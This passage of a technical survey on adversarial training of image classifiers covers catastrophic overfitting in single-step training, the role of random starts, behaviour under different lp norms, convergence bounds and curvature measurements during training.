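where H is the matrix of second derivatives in the input. FGSM maximises the first two terms and ignores the third. The linear gain is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which grows in proportion to ε. The curvature term can be as large as $\tfrac12\kappa d\epsilon^2$, where κ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, because a corner of the cube has squared length $d\epsilon^2$. As the radius grows, the ignored term catches up.

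In one dimension, suppose the loss changes by δ − 5δ² and the radius is 0.2. FGSM steps to δ = 0.2, where the change is zero. The worst perturbation is δ = 0.1, where the loss is higher by 0.05. Training on the FGSM example therefore misses this increase. The optimiser can also lower the loss at the FGSM point by bending the function more sharply, which makes the network look robust to the attack it trains on but does not protect it against the smaller perturbations in between.

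Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at radius 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it trains the network on more varied perturbations, not only on corners of the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety isn't needed.

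Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. After one step of length ρ from a uniform start and clipping, its average $\ell_2$ length is at most

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\rho^2}{2}-\frac{\rho^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

At ρ = 1.25ε this is about 0.89 of the length of an FGSM step, equivalent to a plain step of about 7/255. At ρ = 2ε the bound equals the full FGSM length, which fits the zero at 16/255 in the table above. They then trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 and no randomness, and got 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain steps of 8/255. (All three runs used early stopping.)

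*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation, that the random start helps a network recover after it begins to overfit. In one experiment, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness collapsed. The network overfitted and recovered several times and ended up robust. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, which concerns how often the collapse begins.

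Under either explanation, the random start only postpones the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs at each of several radii, with five random seeds per radius. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. At 16/255, early stopping saved some robustness, giving 22.24% robust accuracy compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD. Two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger radii than FGSM.

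To prevent the collapse, GradAlign adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. This worked even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM. *SORA* (2026), which proposes second-order attacks that require little compute, describes GradAlign as using a penalty weight of 0.2 for every network and dataset.

### The failure at different values of p

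Mehouachi and Jabari asked how catastrophic overfitting depends on p. They trained with a single step in the $\ell_p$ direction, keeping the radius at 8/255 for every p, and tested against 50-step PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. On CIFAR-10, models trained with p of 32 or more were the most robust at first, but their robustness then collapsed. Training with low values such as 2 and 4 never caused a collapse, but robust accuracy was only 20% to 40% across their datasets. The value of p at which collapse began varied by dataset. Training on CIFAR-100 already failed at p = 16, while training on SVHN remained stable at higher values than on CIFAR-10.

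Keeping the radius constant makes these results hard to interpret, because the same radius allows much shorter perturbations at low p.

| p, at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Largest $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 1.35 |
| ∞ | 1.74 |

An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.03 is only 6% of the customary 0.5, so training with low $p$ could be stable simply because the steps are short, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment with a step size of 7/255.

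Mehouachi and Jabari instead stress how concentrated the gradient is. They measure this with $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which is 1 if a single entry carries the whole gradient and d if all entries have the same size. The ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins. The timing alone doesn't show which causes the other, but the Taylor expansion makes it plausible that concentration contributes to the collapse. For a gradient of given $\ell_2$ length, concentration lowers the linear gain $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ but not the possible curvature term $\tfrac12\kappa d\epsilon^2$, so FGSM becomes less reliable.

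Their method picks p separately for each image, choosing a lower value when the gradient is concentrated, and uses 1.02 times the compute of FGSM training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a percentage point of the best single-step methods. On ImageNet at $\ell_\infty$ radius 6/255, they report 19.79% robust accuracy, compared with 16.49% for FGSM with a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. At the same radius, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, but they did not repeat the run with other seeds. The training set-ups also differ, so it is unclear which version fails first on ImageNet.

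Croce and Hein found that adversarial training is still prone to catastrophic overfitting when p is lowered to 1, even with multi-step PGD. Maini and colleagues had earlier reported less than 8% robust accuracy at radius 12. Croce and Hein suspect that standard $\ell_1$ PGD always changes about the same number of input values, so the network is never trained on the rest of the perturbation set. Training with ten steps of $\ell_1$-APGD, which varies that number, gave 60.3% robust accuracy under their $\ell_1$ AutoAttack, more than eight percentage points above the next best model.

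The problem is worse when the adversary may change a few pixels by any amount. The $\ell_0$ "norm" counts the changed pixels, but it is not a true norm and its ball is not convex, so projection can increase the distance between two points. The projection keeps the k largest entries of a perturbation, which is a discontinuous operation, so Kanai and colleagues' objection to projection would be justified in this case.

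In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes to at most 20 pixels. Training with a 20-step attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy under a strong ensemble of sparse attacks, compared with 0.0% for training with a one-step attack.

Under $\ell_\infty$, a collapsed network is often vulnerable to a shortened version of the single step, as in the one-dimensional example. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this holds for sparse changes by scaling down the one-step perturbation. The collapsed network's accuracy was 77.5% on clean images, 90.4% under the full one-step perturbation, and 69.1% at the most damaging scale, a fifth of the full size. The single step had changed the wrong pixels, and rescaling it could not correct that. Random starts and GradAlign, which help under $\ell_\infty$, were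 ineffective or insufficient here, and Zhong and colleagues turned to smoothing the training loss instead.

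## How fast adversarial training converges

A larger smoothness constant forces gradient descent to take more, shorter steps. For robust logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ radius of $\epsilon=0.5$, $L_{\theta\theta}=1$, $L_{\theta x}=2$ and a weight vector whose length stays at or above $\theta_{\min}=0.1$, the bound $L_{\theta\theta}+\epsilon L_{\theta x}/\theta_{\min}$ for linear models gives a smoothness constant of 11, compared with 1 for the clean loss. Every step is then guaranteed to lower the robust loss if the step size is below about 0.18, whereas the threshold for the clean loss is 2.

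The number of steps grows in proportion. Let F be the average robust loss over the training set, and let Δ be the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value. If F has smoothness constant L, a step of size 1/L lowers it by at least $\|\nabla F\|^2/(2L)$. T such steps cannot lower it by more than Δ in total, so at least one of the T gradients satisfies

$$\|\nabla F\|^2\le\frac{2L\Delta}{T}.$$

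Gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient has length r or less within $2L\Delta/r^2$ steps. Here L is the smoothness constant of the loss, and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and its lowest possible value. With Δ = 1 and r = 0.1, the bound is 200 steps for L = 1 and 2,200 for L = 11. Because a network's loss isn't convex, this kind of bound guarantees only a short gradient, which can also occur at a poor local minimum.

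### When the inner problem is strongly concave

Real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and its attack stops short of the maximum. Wang and colleagues prove a rate that allows for both. They assume that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input over the whole perturbation set, which makes F smooth with $L=L_{\theta\theta}+L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}/\mu$. Let σ² bound the variance of the batch gradient, and let $\bar c$ bound their measure c, the most that the linear approximation at the attack's δ could still gain inside the ball. With a suitable fixed step size and large enough T,

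$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\bar c}{\mu},$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over the random batches. The first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the length of the gradient takes 16 times as many steps. Without noise it would take four times as many.

The second term is an error floor that more training cannot lower. By strong concavity, the attack's δ is within $\sqrt{\bar c/\mu}$ of the true maximiser, so the parameter gradient is off by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\bar c/\mu}$. The floor is twice the square of this bound. With $L_{\theta x}=2$, $\mu=1$ and $\bar c=0.01$, the floor is 0.08, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.28. An attack 100 times as accurate, with $\bar c=0.0001$, would reduce that length to 0.028.

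Losses are rarely concave in the input, so the strong concavity assumption is hard to accept for the usual $\ell_\infty$ cube. Wang and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues in support, but that method obtains concavity only by changing the adversary's problem. The algorithm also doesn't enforce the accuracy assumption, because it stops attacking after ten steps whether or not c has reached its target.

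The theorem also doesn't explain why their method works. The method uses loose attacks early in training, and in the bound a looser attack can only raise the floor. Yet a wide residual network trained this way on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 reached 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

### The Moreau envelope

Without strong concavity, the robust loss can have kinks, and the length of its gradient is then a poor measure of progress. But if the clean loss is smooth, the robust loss is still weakly convex with constant $L_{\theta\theta}$, for every norm and radius. That is enough for a guarantee, provided we measure progress on a smoothed version of F called the Moreau envelope:

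$$M(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\Big[F(\theta')+L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\Big].$$

The penalty outweighs any downward curvature in F, so the minimum lies at a single point $\hat\theta$. The envelope is differentiable even where F has a kink, and its gradient is

$$\nabla M(\theta)=2L_{\theta\theta}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

If this gradient is small, θ is close to $\hat\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ is nearly stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the gradients around it has norm at most $\|\nabla M(\theta)\|$. For a smooth F, the norms of ∇M and ∇F differ by at most a factor of two, so we lose little by using one in place of the other.

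For the function |θ| and a penalty of $(\theta'-\theta)^2$, the envelope is θ² when |θ| is at most 1/2 and |θ| − 1/4 otherwise, so a parabola replaces the kink at θ = 0.

The stochastic subgradient method is stochastic gradient descent, except that at a kink it may use any of the gradients that meet there. Researchers had long known that it approaches stationary points of weakly convex functions, but not how fast. *Stochastic Methods for Composite and Weakly Convex Optimization Problems* (2017) proved that a family of related methods converges with probability 1, but gave no rate. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) showed in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$ on weakly convex functions* that the envelope's gradient shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-1/4}$ after k steps. Reducing the gradient's length to r therefore takes on the order of $1/r^4$ steps. *Stochastic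 model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) extends this bound to a much wider family of algorithms.

In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan apply the idea to min-max problems where the attack comes within τ of the maximum loss. The argument is short. Suppose one step moves the parameters from θ to θ − αg, where g is the parameter gradient at the attack's perturbation. If we use the old $\hat\theta$ as a candidate in the envelope's minimum at the new point, we get

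$$M(\theta-\alpha g)\le M(\theta)+2\alpha L_{\theta\theta}\,g\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)+\alpha^2L_{\theta\theta}\|g\|^2.$$

The lower bound that weak convexity gives for inexact attacks, combined with the definition of $\hat\theta$, yields

$$g\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)\le\tau-\frac{\|\nabla M(\theta)\|^2}{4L_{\theta\theta}}.$$

So the step points towards $\hat\theta$ unless the envelope's gradient is already short or the attack is poor. Since g is no longer than $L_\theta$, adding up T steps and choosing the best fixed α gives

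$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla M(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4L_\theta\sqrt{\frac{L_{\theta\theta}\Delta}{T}}+4L_{\theta\theta}\tau.$$

This bound has the same form as Wang and colleagues', with $L_\theta$ in place of σ. Neither ε nor $L_{\theta x}$ appears in it explicitly. Its floor, unlike theirs, does not diverge as μ goes to zero.

The table gives the number of steps needed to reach gradient length r with an exact attack, according to each bound. The figures in brackets are for r = 0.1 with every other constant equal to 1.

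| Robust loss | Full gradients | Random batches |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, constant L | $2L\Delta/r^2$ (200) | $16\sigma^2L\Delta/r^4$ (160,000) |
| Weakly convex, gradient of the envelope | $16L_\theta^2L_{\theta\theta}\Delta/r^4$ (160,000) | the same (160,000) |

Kinks are therefore expensive for full gradient descent, but with random batches the guaranteed rate is of the same order with or without them. Since nearly everyone trains on batches, non-smoothness alone doesn't explain why adversarial training is slow. (These are worst-case bounds, and either kind of training may do much better.)

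Approximate smoothness falls between the two rows. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) remark in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* that optimisation researchers rarely study it because it cannot improve on the rate for general non-smooth functions. That is true of the eventual rate, but approximate smoothness does help early on. While the gradient norm exceeds $4\eta$, a full gradient step of size $1/\beta$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla F\|^2/(4\beta)$, half the drop that smoothness would guarantee. Gradient descent therefore keeps the fast $1/r^2$ step count until the gradient norm falls to about $4\eta=8\epsilon L_{\theta x}$.

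### Gradients that do not vanish

Liu and colleagues studied what happens after that point. Their Theorem 2 covers stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size of $1/(L_{\theta\theta}\sqrt T)$ and bounds how often the gradient of the robust loss is long. For large T and any k ≥ 2, they state that

$$P\big(\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|>k\,\epsilon L_{\theta x}\big)<\frac{4}{k^2-2k+4}.$$

When ε = 0, this reduces to the familiar result that gradients shrink towards zero. When ε is positive, it allows gradients with norm proportional to ε, however long training runs.

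The printed formula contains an algebra mistake. The inequality just before it in the proof gives $4/(k-2)^2$, which is below 1 only when k exceeds 4. At k = 6, the corrected bound on the probability is 0.25, compared with 0.14 from the printed formula. The proof also replaces the average length of a batch gradient with the length of the average gradient, which is correct only when there is no noise. For full gradients, the same argument gives a simpler bound of $4\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ on the root-mean-square length of the gradient over a long run.

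These upper bounds don't show that gradients stay large, but the experiments do. In the last 2,000 updates of training on CIFAR-10, the batch gradients were almost zero for an ordinarily trained network. Under adversarial training they were larger with each increase in the $\ell_\infty$ radius, up to 8/255. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's parameters are still bouncing around at the end. In the first 2,000 updates, a larger radius instead gave smaller gradients, the parameters moved less, and the robust training error fell more slowly. Liu and colleagues compare this with the linear models for which a large enough radius makes θ = 0 the best choice.

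Gradients can still be long at the end of training when the model is close to a minimum. In the earlier example of |θ|, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 alternates between 0.03 and −0.07. Both points are within 0.07 of the minimum, but the gradient has length 1 at each. The gradient of the envelope has length only 0.06 at the first point and 0.14 at the second. With a step size of 0.001, the iterates end up within 0.001 of zero, and the gradient of |θ| still has length 1.

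Liu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this harmless kind of bouncing, but also with a model stuck well above the minimum. The envelope's gradient could distinguish the two cases, but computing it requires solving a small training problem at each point, which may be why people measure the ordinary gradient instead.

### Robust logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression is convex, so we can ask for the loss itself to converge. Suppose that some linear model classifies every training example correctly under every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius ε. The robust loss then has no finite minimiser, so what matters is the direction of θ, which alone determines the predictions. Let u be the vector of Euclidean length 1 with the largest worst-case margin,

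$$\gamma=\max_{\|u\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\,u\cdot x_i-\epsilon\|u\|_1\big).$$

Li, Fang and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent converges to this direction, with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ after $t$ steps. According to Feng and Paudice, the 2020 proof needs a step size that is exponentially small in $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, the step size could be at most about $10^{-24}$ if the constant in the exponent were 1.

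Feng and Paudice prove convergence for every constant step size, with an error of order ln ln t / ln t. To see why a large step does no lasting harm, write the update for the total loss as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\sum_i s_i\big(y_ix_i-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_t)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is close to 1 for an example that the adversary can get misclassified by a wide margin, and close to 0 for one that is safe. Each vector in the sum has a component of at least γ along u, whatever the signs of the weights. Every step therefore makes progress along u, however large α is. Let v be the progress so far. Some example always has a worst-case margin of at most γv, so its $s_i$ is at least $\tfrac12e^{-\gamma v}$, and progress cannot stall. Adding up the steps gives

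$$v\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\Big(1+\frac{\alpha\gamma^2t}{2}\Big).$$

The harder part of the proof shows that the component of θ perpendicular to u grows no faster than ln ln t. The ratio of the two gives the convergence rate.

The rate ln ln t / ln t is very slow. Ignoring constants, it is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice also show that it can't be improved in general, using two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with perturbation radius 1/4. The adversary can cancel the second feature of the first example, so the best direction is (1, 0). For positive weights, the worst-case margins are θ₁/4 and (θ₁ + θ₂)/4. The second example keeps increasing θ₂, but by less and less, and the weights grow as θ₁ ≈ 4 ln t and θ₂ ≈ 4 ln ln t. The direction therefore approaches (1, 0) only because θ₁ grows faster than θ₂, and the ratio θ₂/θ₁ shrinks as ln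 ln t / ln t.

The loss falls much faster than the error in direction. For any fixed dataset and step size, the loss is at most of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

### A bad dataset for every time budget

Large steps help in clean logistic regression. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2024 that the loss may go up and down at first but falls at every step after some finite time. If we know the number of steps T in advance, a step size proportional to T brings the loss down to about 1/T².

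Feng and Paudice show that both results can fail for the $\ell_\infty$ robust loss. For any radius ε between 0 and 2 and any T > 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the robust loss after T steps from θ = 0 is at least ln(1 + ε/192), whatever the step size. It contains a single example with label +1,

$$x=\big(2,\,\tfrac1q,\,\tfrac1q,\dots,\tfrac1q\big),\qquad q=4T^2,$$

with q² = 16T⁴ copies of the small feature. The adversary can reverse the sign of every small feature but can only reduce the first one to 2 − ε. The best model uses the first feature alone, and it classifies the example robustly.

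Gradient descent begins by using all the features. At θ = 0 the weights have no signs for the adversary to exploit, so the first step raises the first weight to α and each small weight to α/(2q). The absolute values of the small weights add up to αq/2 = 2αT², and the adversary reduces the margin by ε times that sum.

The next step overcorrects by lowering every small weight by almost αε. Each was only α/(2q) above zero, so they all land near −αε. The step after that brings them back to just above zero. This is the same oscillation as for |θ|, in 16T⁴ coordinates at once. Throughout the first T steps, the small weights reduce the worst-case margin by at least αεT²/2. The first weight contributes at most 4αT, which is less than an eighth of that, so the worst-case margin is still negative at time T.

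With a small step size, the oscillation is harmless, but the first weight has too little time to grow. The argument for large steps works when α is at least $16\ln(8\epsilon qT)/(\epsilon q)$. Below that value, the worst-case margin at time T is less than $16\ln(8\epsilon qT)/(\epsilon T)$, and the model cannot make confident predictions.

When T is large, the bound on the margin gives a much larger lower bound on the loss than the constant in the theorem. At ε = 1, that constant is 0.005, and the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693. The bound on the margin shows that the loss must still be at least 0.061 after 100 steps on the dataset built for T = 100. After 10,000 steps on the dataset built for T = 10,000, it must be at least 0.668, which is close to its starting value.

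This is consistent with the 1/t bound for a fixed dataset. For a fixed dataset, q is constant, and the small weights stay within a fixed distance of zero however long training runs. The first weight grows without limit and eventually outweighs the small ones, so the loss goes to zero. But the constant in the 1/t bound depends on the dataset, and Feng and Paudice choose the dataset after they know T, so no single training time guarantees a small loss on every dataset.

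The loss in this example converges to zero but rises infinitely often along the way. Late in training, two consecutive steps can take the small weights from positive to negative and back. Each small weight ends up higher by about 2αs/q, where s is the example's current weight in the gradient. Over q² coordinates, this lowers the margin by about 2αs(εq − 1), while the change in the first weight raises it by only 2αs(2 − ε)². Feng and Paudice note that these rises occur between points where the loss is differentiable, so they don't depend on which gradient we choose at a kink.

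The conditions on ε and T require T to be at least 33, for which the construction needs about 19 million features. T = 100 needs 1.6 billion. The construction therefore proves nothing about images of CIFAR-10's size. It does show how much dimension matters under $\ell_\infty$. The term ε sign(θ) in the gradient has Euclidean length up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so here $L_\theta$ can be about 4εT². Then a guarantee that divides $L_\theta$ by $\sqrt T$, as the envelope bound does, is useless.

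Under $\ell_2$ the corresponding term has length ε in any dimension, and the trick fails. Let G bound the length of the gradient and γ be the largest worst-case margin under $\ell_2$. The standard argument for convex functions, with step size $1/\sqrt T$ and one example, bounds the average robust loss over T steps by

$$\frac1T+\frac{(\ln T)^2}{2\gamma^2\sqrt T}+\frac{G^2}{2\sqrt T}.$$

This goes to zero at a rate that depends on the data only through γ and G, and G is at most the length of x plus ε.

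### Very wide networks

For neural networks, the proofs that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss, rather than only a small gradient, apply to extremely wide networks. When a network is wide enough, training can fit the data while changing each parameter very little, and the network is almost linear in its parameters θ over such small changes. The loss is then nearly convex in θ for any choice of perturbations. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai et al., 2019) combines this with tools from online learning, which allows the loss to change arbitrarily at each step, so the proof holds even if the worst perturbation jumps as θ changes.

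Their result requires a network width that grows exponentially with the input dimension. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) showed that polynomial width is enough for two-layer ReLU networks if the training inputs are well separated.

These theorems bound the loss at the perturbations that the training attack finds. If the attack is weak, the true robust loss can still be high, as after catastrophic overfitting. The theorems also cover only the training examples, and low robust loss on those does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples for networks whose parameters stay as close to their starting values as these theorems require, even when the networks classify clean test inputs well. The parameters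 of networks that adversarial training makes robust in practice probably move much further from their starting values, outside the range that the convergence proofs cover.

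## Curvature measured during training

The constants in these theorems are worst cases over all parameters, which makes them impractical to compute for a real network. Researchers instead measure the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, at the parameters that training visits. Two studies of adversarial training reached results that seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that a larger radius leads to sharper minima, while Feng and Paudice found that adversarial training reduces the sharpness to well below its level in ordinary training.

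### Gradients and eigenvalues at four radii

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They used ten-step PGD and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50.

The batch gradients had lengths of roughly 1 to 10 in the first 2,000 updates and roughly 0.001 to 1 in the last 2,000. A larger radius shortens them early in training and lengthens them at the end. MNIST networks behaved the same way.

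Liu and colleagues attribute the slow start at large radii to dead units, ReLU units that output zero for every training image. Perturbations don't change a dead unit's output, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If every unit in a layer dies, no gradient reaches the earlier layers and the network gives the same output for every image, much like the linear models that collapse to θ = 0. In practice this happens mostly to narrow networks at large radii.

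At the end of training, the team estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix. The top eigenvalues grew consistently with the radius, on a logarithmic plot marked from 0.1 to 10. To check whether this growth only reflected the scale of the loss, the team divided the eigenvalues by the average robust loss at randomly drawn parameters. That average was 2.3034 at radius 0 and 2.3071 at radius 8/255, so the division barely changed how the eigenvalues compared across radii. Both averages are close to ln 10 ≈ 2.3026, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Dividing by them therefore can't correct for differences that arise during training, one of which is probably large.

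With cross-entropy, curvature depends on confidence. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive the second derivatives for the weights of a network's last layer. If that layer receives a list of features φ and the network assigns probabilities $p_j$ to the classes, the eigenvalues for one example add up to

$$\|\phi\|_2^2\,\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

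The bracket is 0.002 when the network gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.999. It is about 300 times as large, 0.62, when the top class has probability 0.6 and the other nine share the rest equally. An ordinarily trained network is very confident on its training images, and an adversarially trained one is much less confident on its perturbed images. That difference alone would explain some of the growth in the eigenvalues.

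Liu and colleagues prove a theorem for logistic regression that relies on the same mechanism. As long as the model classifies every perturbed example correctly, a larger radius makes it less confident, and they conclude that the curvature rises in every direction. However, they set $\|\theta\|_q=1$ before differentiating, so their second derivatives ignore changes in the norm. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the conclusion holds only for directions that leave $\|\theta\|_1$ unchanged. For example, with x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and θ = (0.5, 0.5), their formula gives a largest Hessian eigenvalue that rises from 0.272 to 0.294 as ε goes from 0 to 0.25. The largest eigenvalue for the actual robust loss falls to 0.147, because the adversary shrinks the features that the model multiplies by its weights.

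### Moving along the sharpest direction

If the robust loss is hard to optimise because the worst perturbations change abruptly, these perturbations should change most where the loss is most curved. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving the trained parameters θ a distance a in opposite directions along v, to θ + av and θ − av, and attacking both networks. They computed the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each training image, for values of a up to 1.

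When v was a random direction, the robust error stayed the same and the perturbations remained very similar. When v was the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the robust error rose sharply with a and the perturbations were much less similar.

This supports a link between curvature and changing attacks, but it doesn't establish that the gradient jumps. The similarity fell over a finite distance, as it would if the perturbations changed quickly but continuously. A random direction is also a weak comparison, because the average curvature along random directions is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of parameters, which is tiny for a network with millions of parameters. A unit step in such a direction hardly changes the network's behavior, so the attack should change little too.

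### Full-batch training at a constant step size

Feng and Paudice tracked the sharpness throughout training, using gradient descent on the whole training set. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues had described how, in ordinary training, sharpness typically rises until it reaches 2/α, where α is the step size, and then hovers there, which they called the edge of stability. Above 2/α, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, as in the earlier example of 2θ², but in neural networks this oscillation tends to push the sharpness back down, and training continues.

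Feng and Paudice used Cohen and colleagues' set-up but added an adversarial attack. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer with squared loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. The $\ell_\infty$ radii were 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and the $\ell_2$ radii ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, all below the usual test values. They generated the adversarial examples with FGSM, and repeat runs with PGD gave consistent results.

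Under adversarial training, the sharpness again rose at first. It then oscillated and drifted downwards, ending far below 2/α in the highlighted runs. During this second stage, the robust loss also oscillated but kept falling. The same two stages appeared on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and with 600 or 800 training images.

The adversarial examples change at every step, so the loss being minimized changes too. To test whether this change alone could explain the decline, Feng and Paudice trained the convolutional network on images with fresh random perturbations at each step. The sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, which rules out small random changes as the cause. The decline may require perturbations that respond to the current parameters, or only ones that raise the loss as much as an attack does. Training with perturbations computed against a different network would help distinguish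 these two explanations.

### A model with two parameters

Feng and Paudice also prove a result for a small model with parameters u and w, whose output on an input z is w(u + z). The only training example is z = 0 with target 0. The loss is the Huber loss, which equals s²/2 for an error s with |s| ≤ 1 and |s| − 1/2 otherwise. An adversary who can shift z by up to ε can increase |u + z| from |u| to |u| + ε, so the robust loss is the Huber loss of (|u| + ε)w.

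Without an adversary, the loss is lowest wherever u or w is zero. Ahn and colleagues showed in 2023 that gradient descent, from starting points chosen to produce the edge of stability, ends at u = 0 with a sharpness of w² just below 2/α. With an adversary, |u| + ε is never zero, so only the points with w = 0 are minima. The sharpness at these points is (|u| + ε)², which could be large, but gradient descent brings u to within order √α of zero before w shrinks to zero. The limiting sharpness is therefore of order α + ε².

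For example, suppose α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and training starts from u = 7.1 and w = 15.8. The final sharpness is then at most about 0.07 by the proof's bounds, but would be close to 200 without the adversary.

The model shows how an attack can remove the sharp minima that ordinary training would reach, but the mechanism doesn't apply to classifiers. At w = 0 the model's output doesn't depend on its input, which is correct only because the target is always zero. A network that distinguishes ships from frogs must use its input, and the proof doesn't establish how sharp that network's minima should be.

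### Whether the two findings conflict

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | full training set | 1,000, from four classes |
| Gradient | small batches, with momentum | all images at once |
| Step size | cut from 0.1 to 0.001 | constant |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared |
| $\ell_\infty$ radii | 2/255 to 8/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 |
| Main comparison | finished networks at different radii | sharpness over the course of training |

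The disagreement probably comes more from the ordinarily trained networks than from the adversarially trained ones. In Feng and Paudice's experiments, ordinary training holds the sharpness near the edge of stability, 2/α, which is 400 for their smallest step size of 0.005. Their squared loss has no factor that makes the curvature vanish as the network grows confident. In Liu and colleagues' experiments the curvature does vanish, and the final step size of 0.001 puts 2/α at 2,000, far above any eigenvalue on their plot. Momentum shifts this threshold, but far too little to matter. Adversarial training therefore looks flat compared with Feng and Paudice's baseline and sharp compared with Liu and colleagues', which has almost no curvature.

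Small batches weaken the connection further. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Andreyev and Beneventano that small-batch training settles near a different edge of stability, which depends on the curvature along the batch gradients, so the sharpness of the full loss can stay below 2/α.

The step-size schedule may also matter. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) tracked the top eigenvalues through adversarial training with a falling step size. They stayed small in the first stage, but in the last stage, at a step size of 0.001, the top eigenvalue was very large and still rising. A smaller step size raises 2/α, so sharp regions that were unstable before become stable. Feng and Paudice never cut the step size, and doing so in their set-up would directly test this explanation.

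The 2024 paper also argues that a sufficiently low robust loss requires large top eigenvalues, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This seems to conflict with Feng and Paudice's curves, where loss and sharpness decline together, although their losses may not have been low enough for the argument to apply.

Neither main experiment compares norms at matched strength. Zhong and colleagues did compare the eigenvalues across norms and found that the loss was roughest under $\ell_0$ attacks, even when the adversary could change only one pixel.

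### What a fixed attack leaves out

Both teams computed the second derivatives with the adversarial examples held fixed. Feng and Paudice call this standard practice, since differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. But it ignores how the worst perturbation changes with θ, which is what creates kinks in the loss.

The omission has a definite direction. If δ is an exact worst perturbation at θ, then for any other parameters θ', as in the argument for weak convexity,

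$$f_\epsilon(\theta')\ge f(\theta';x+\delta),\qquad\text{with equality at }\theta'=\theta.$$

The robust loss thus lies above the fixed-example loss and touches it at θ. Where both have second derivatives, the robust loss curves upwards at least as much in every direction. Fixed-example sharpness is therefore a lower bound on the sharpness of the robust loss for every norm and radius, provided the attack is exact.

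High curvature measurements, like those of Liu and colleagues, therefore imply high curvature in the robust loss, but low measurements don't rule it out. Feng and Paudice observed a decline, which shows that the loss on the current adversarial examples became flatter, but the robust loss itself may have been as rough as before.

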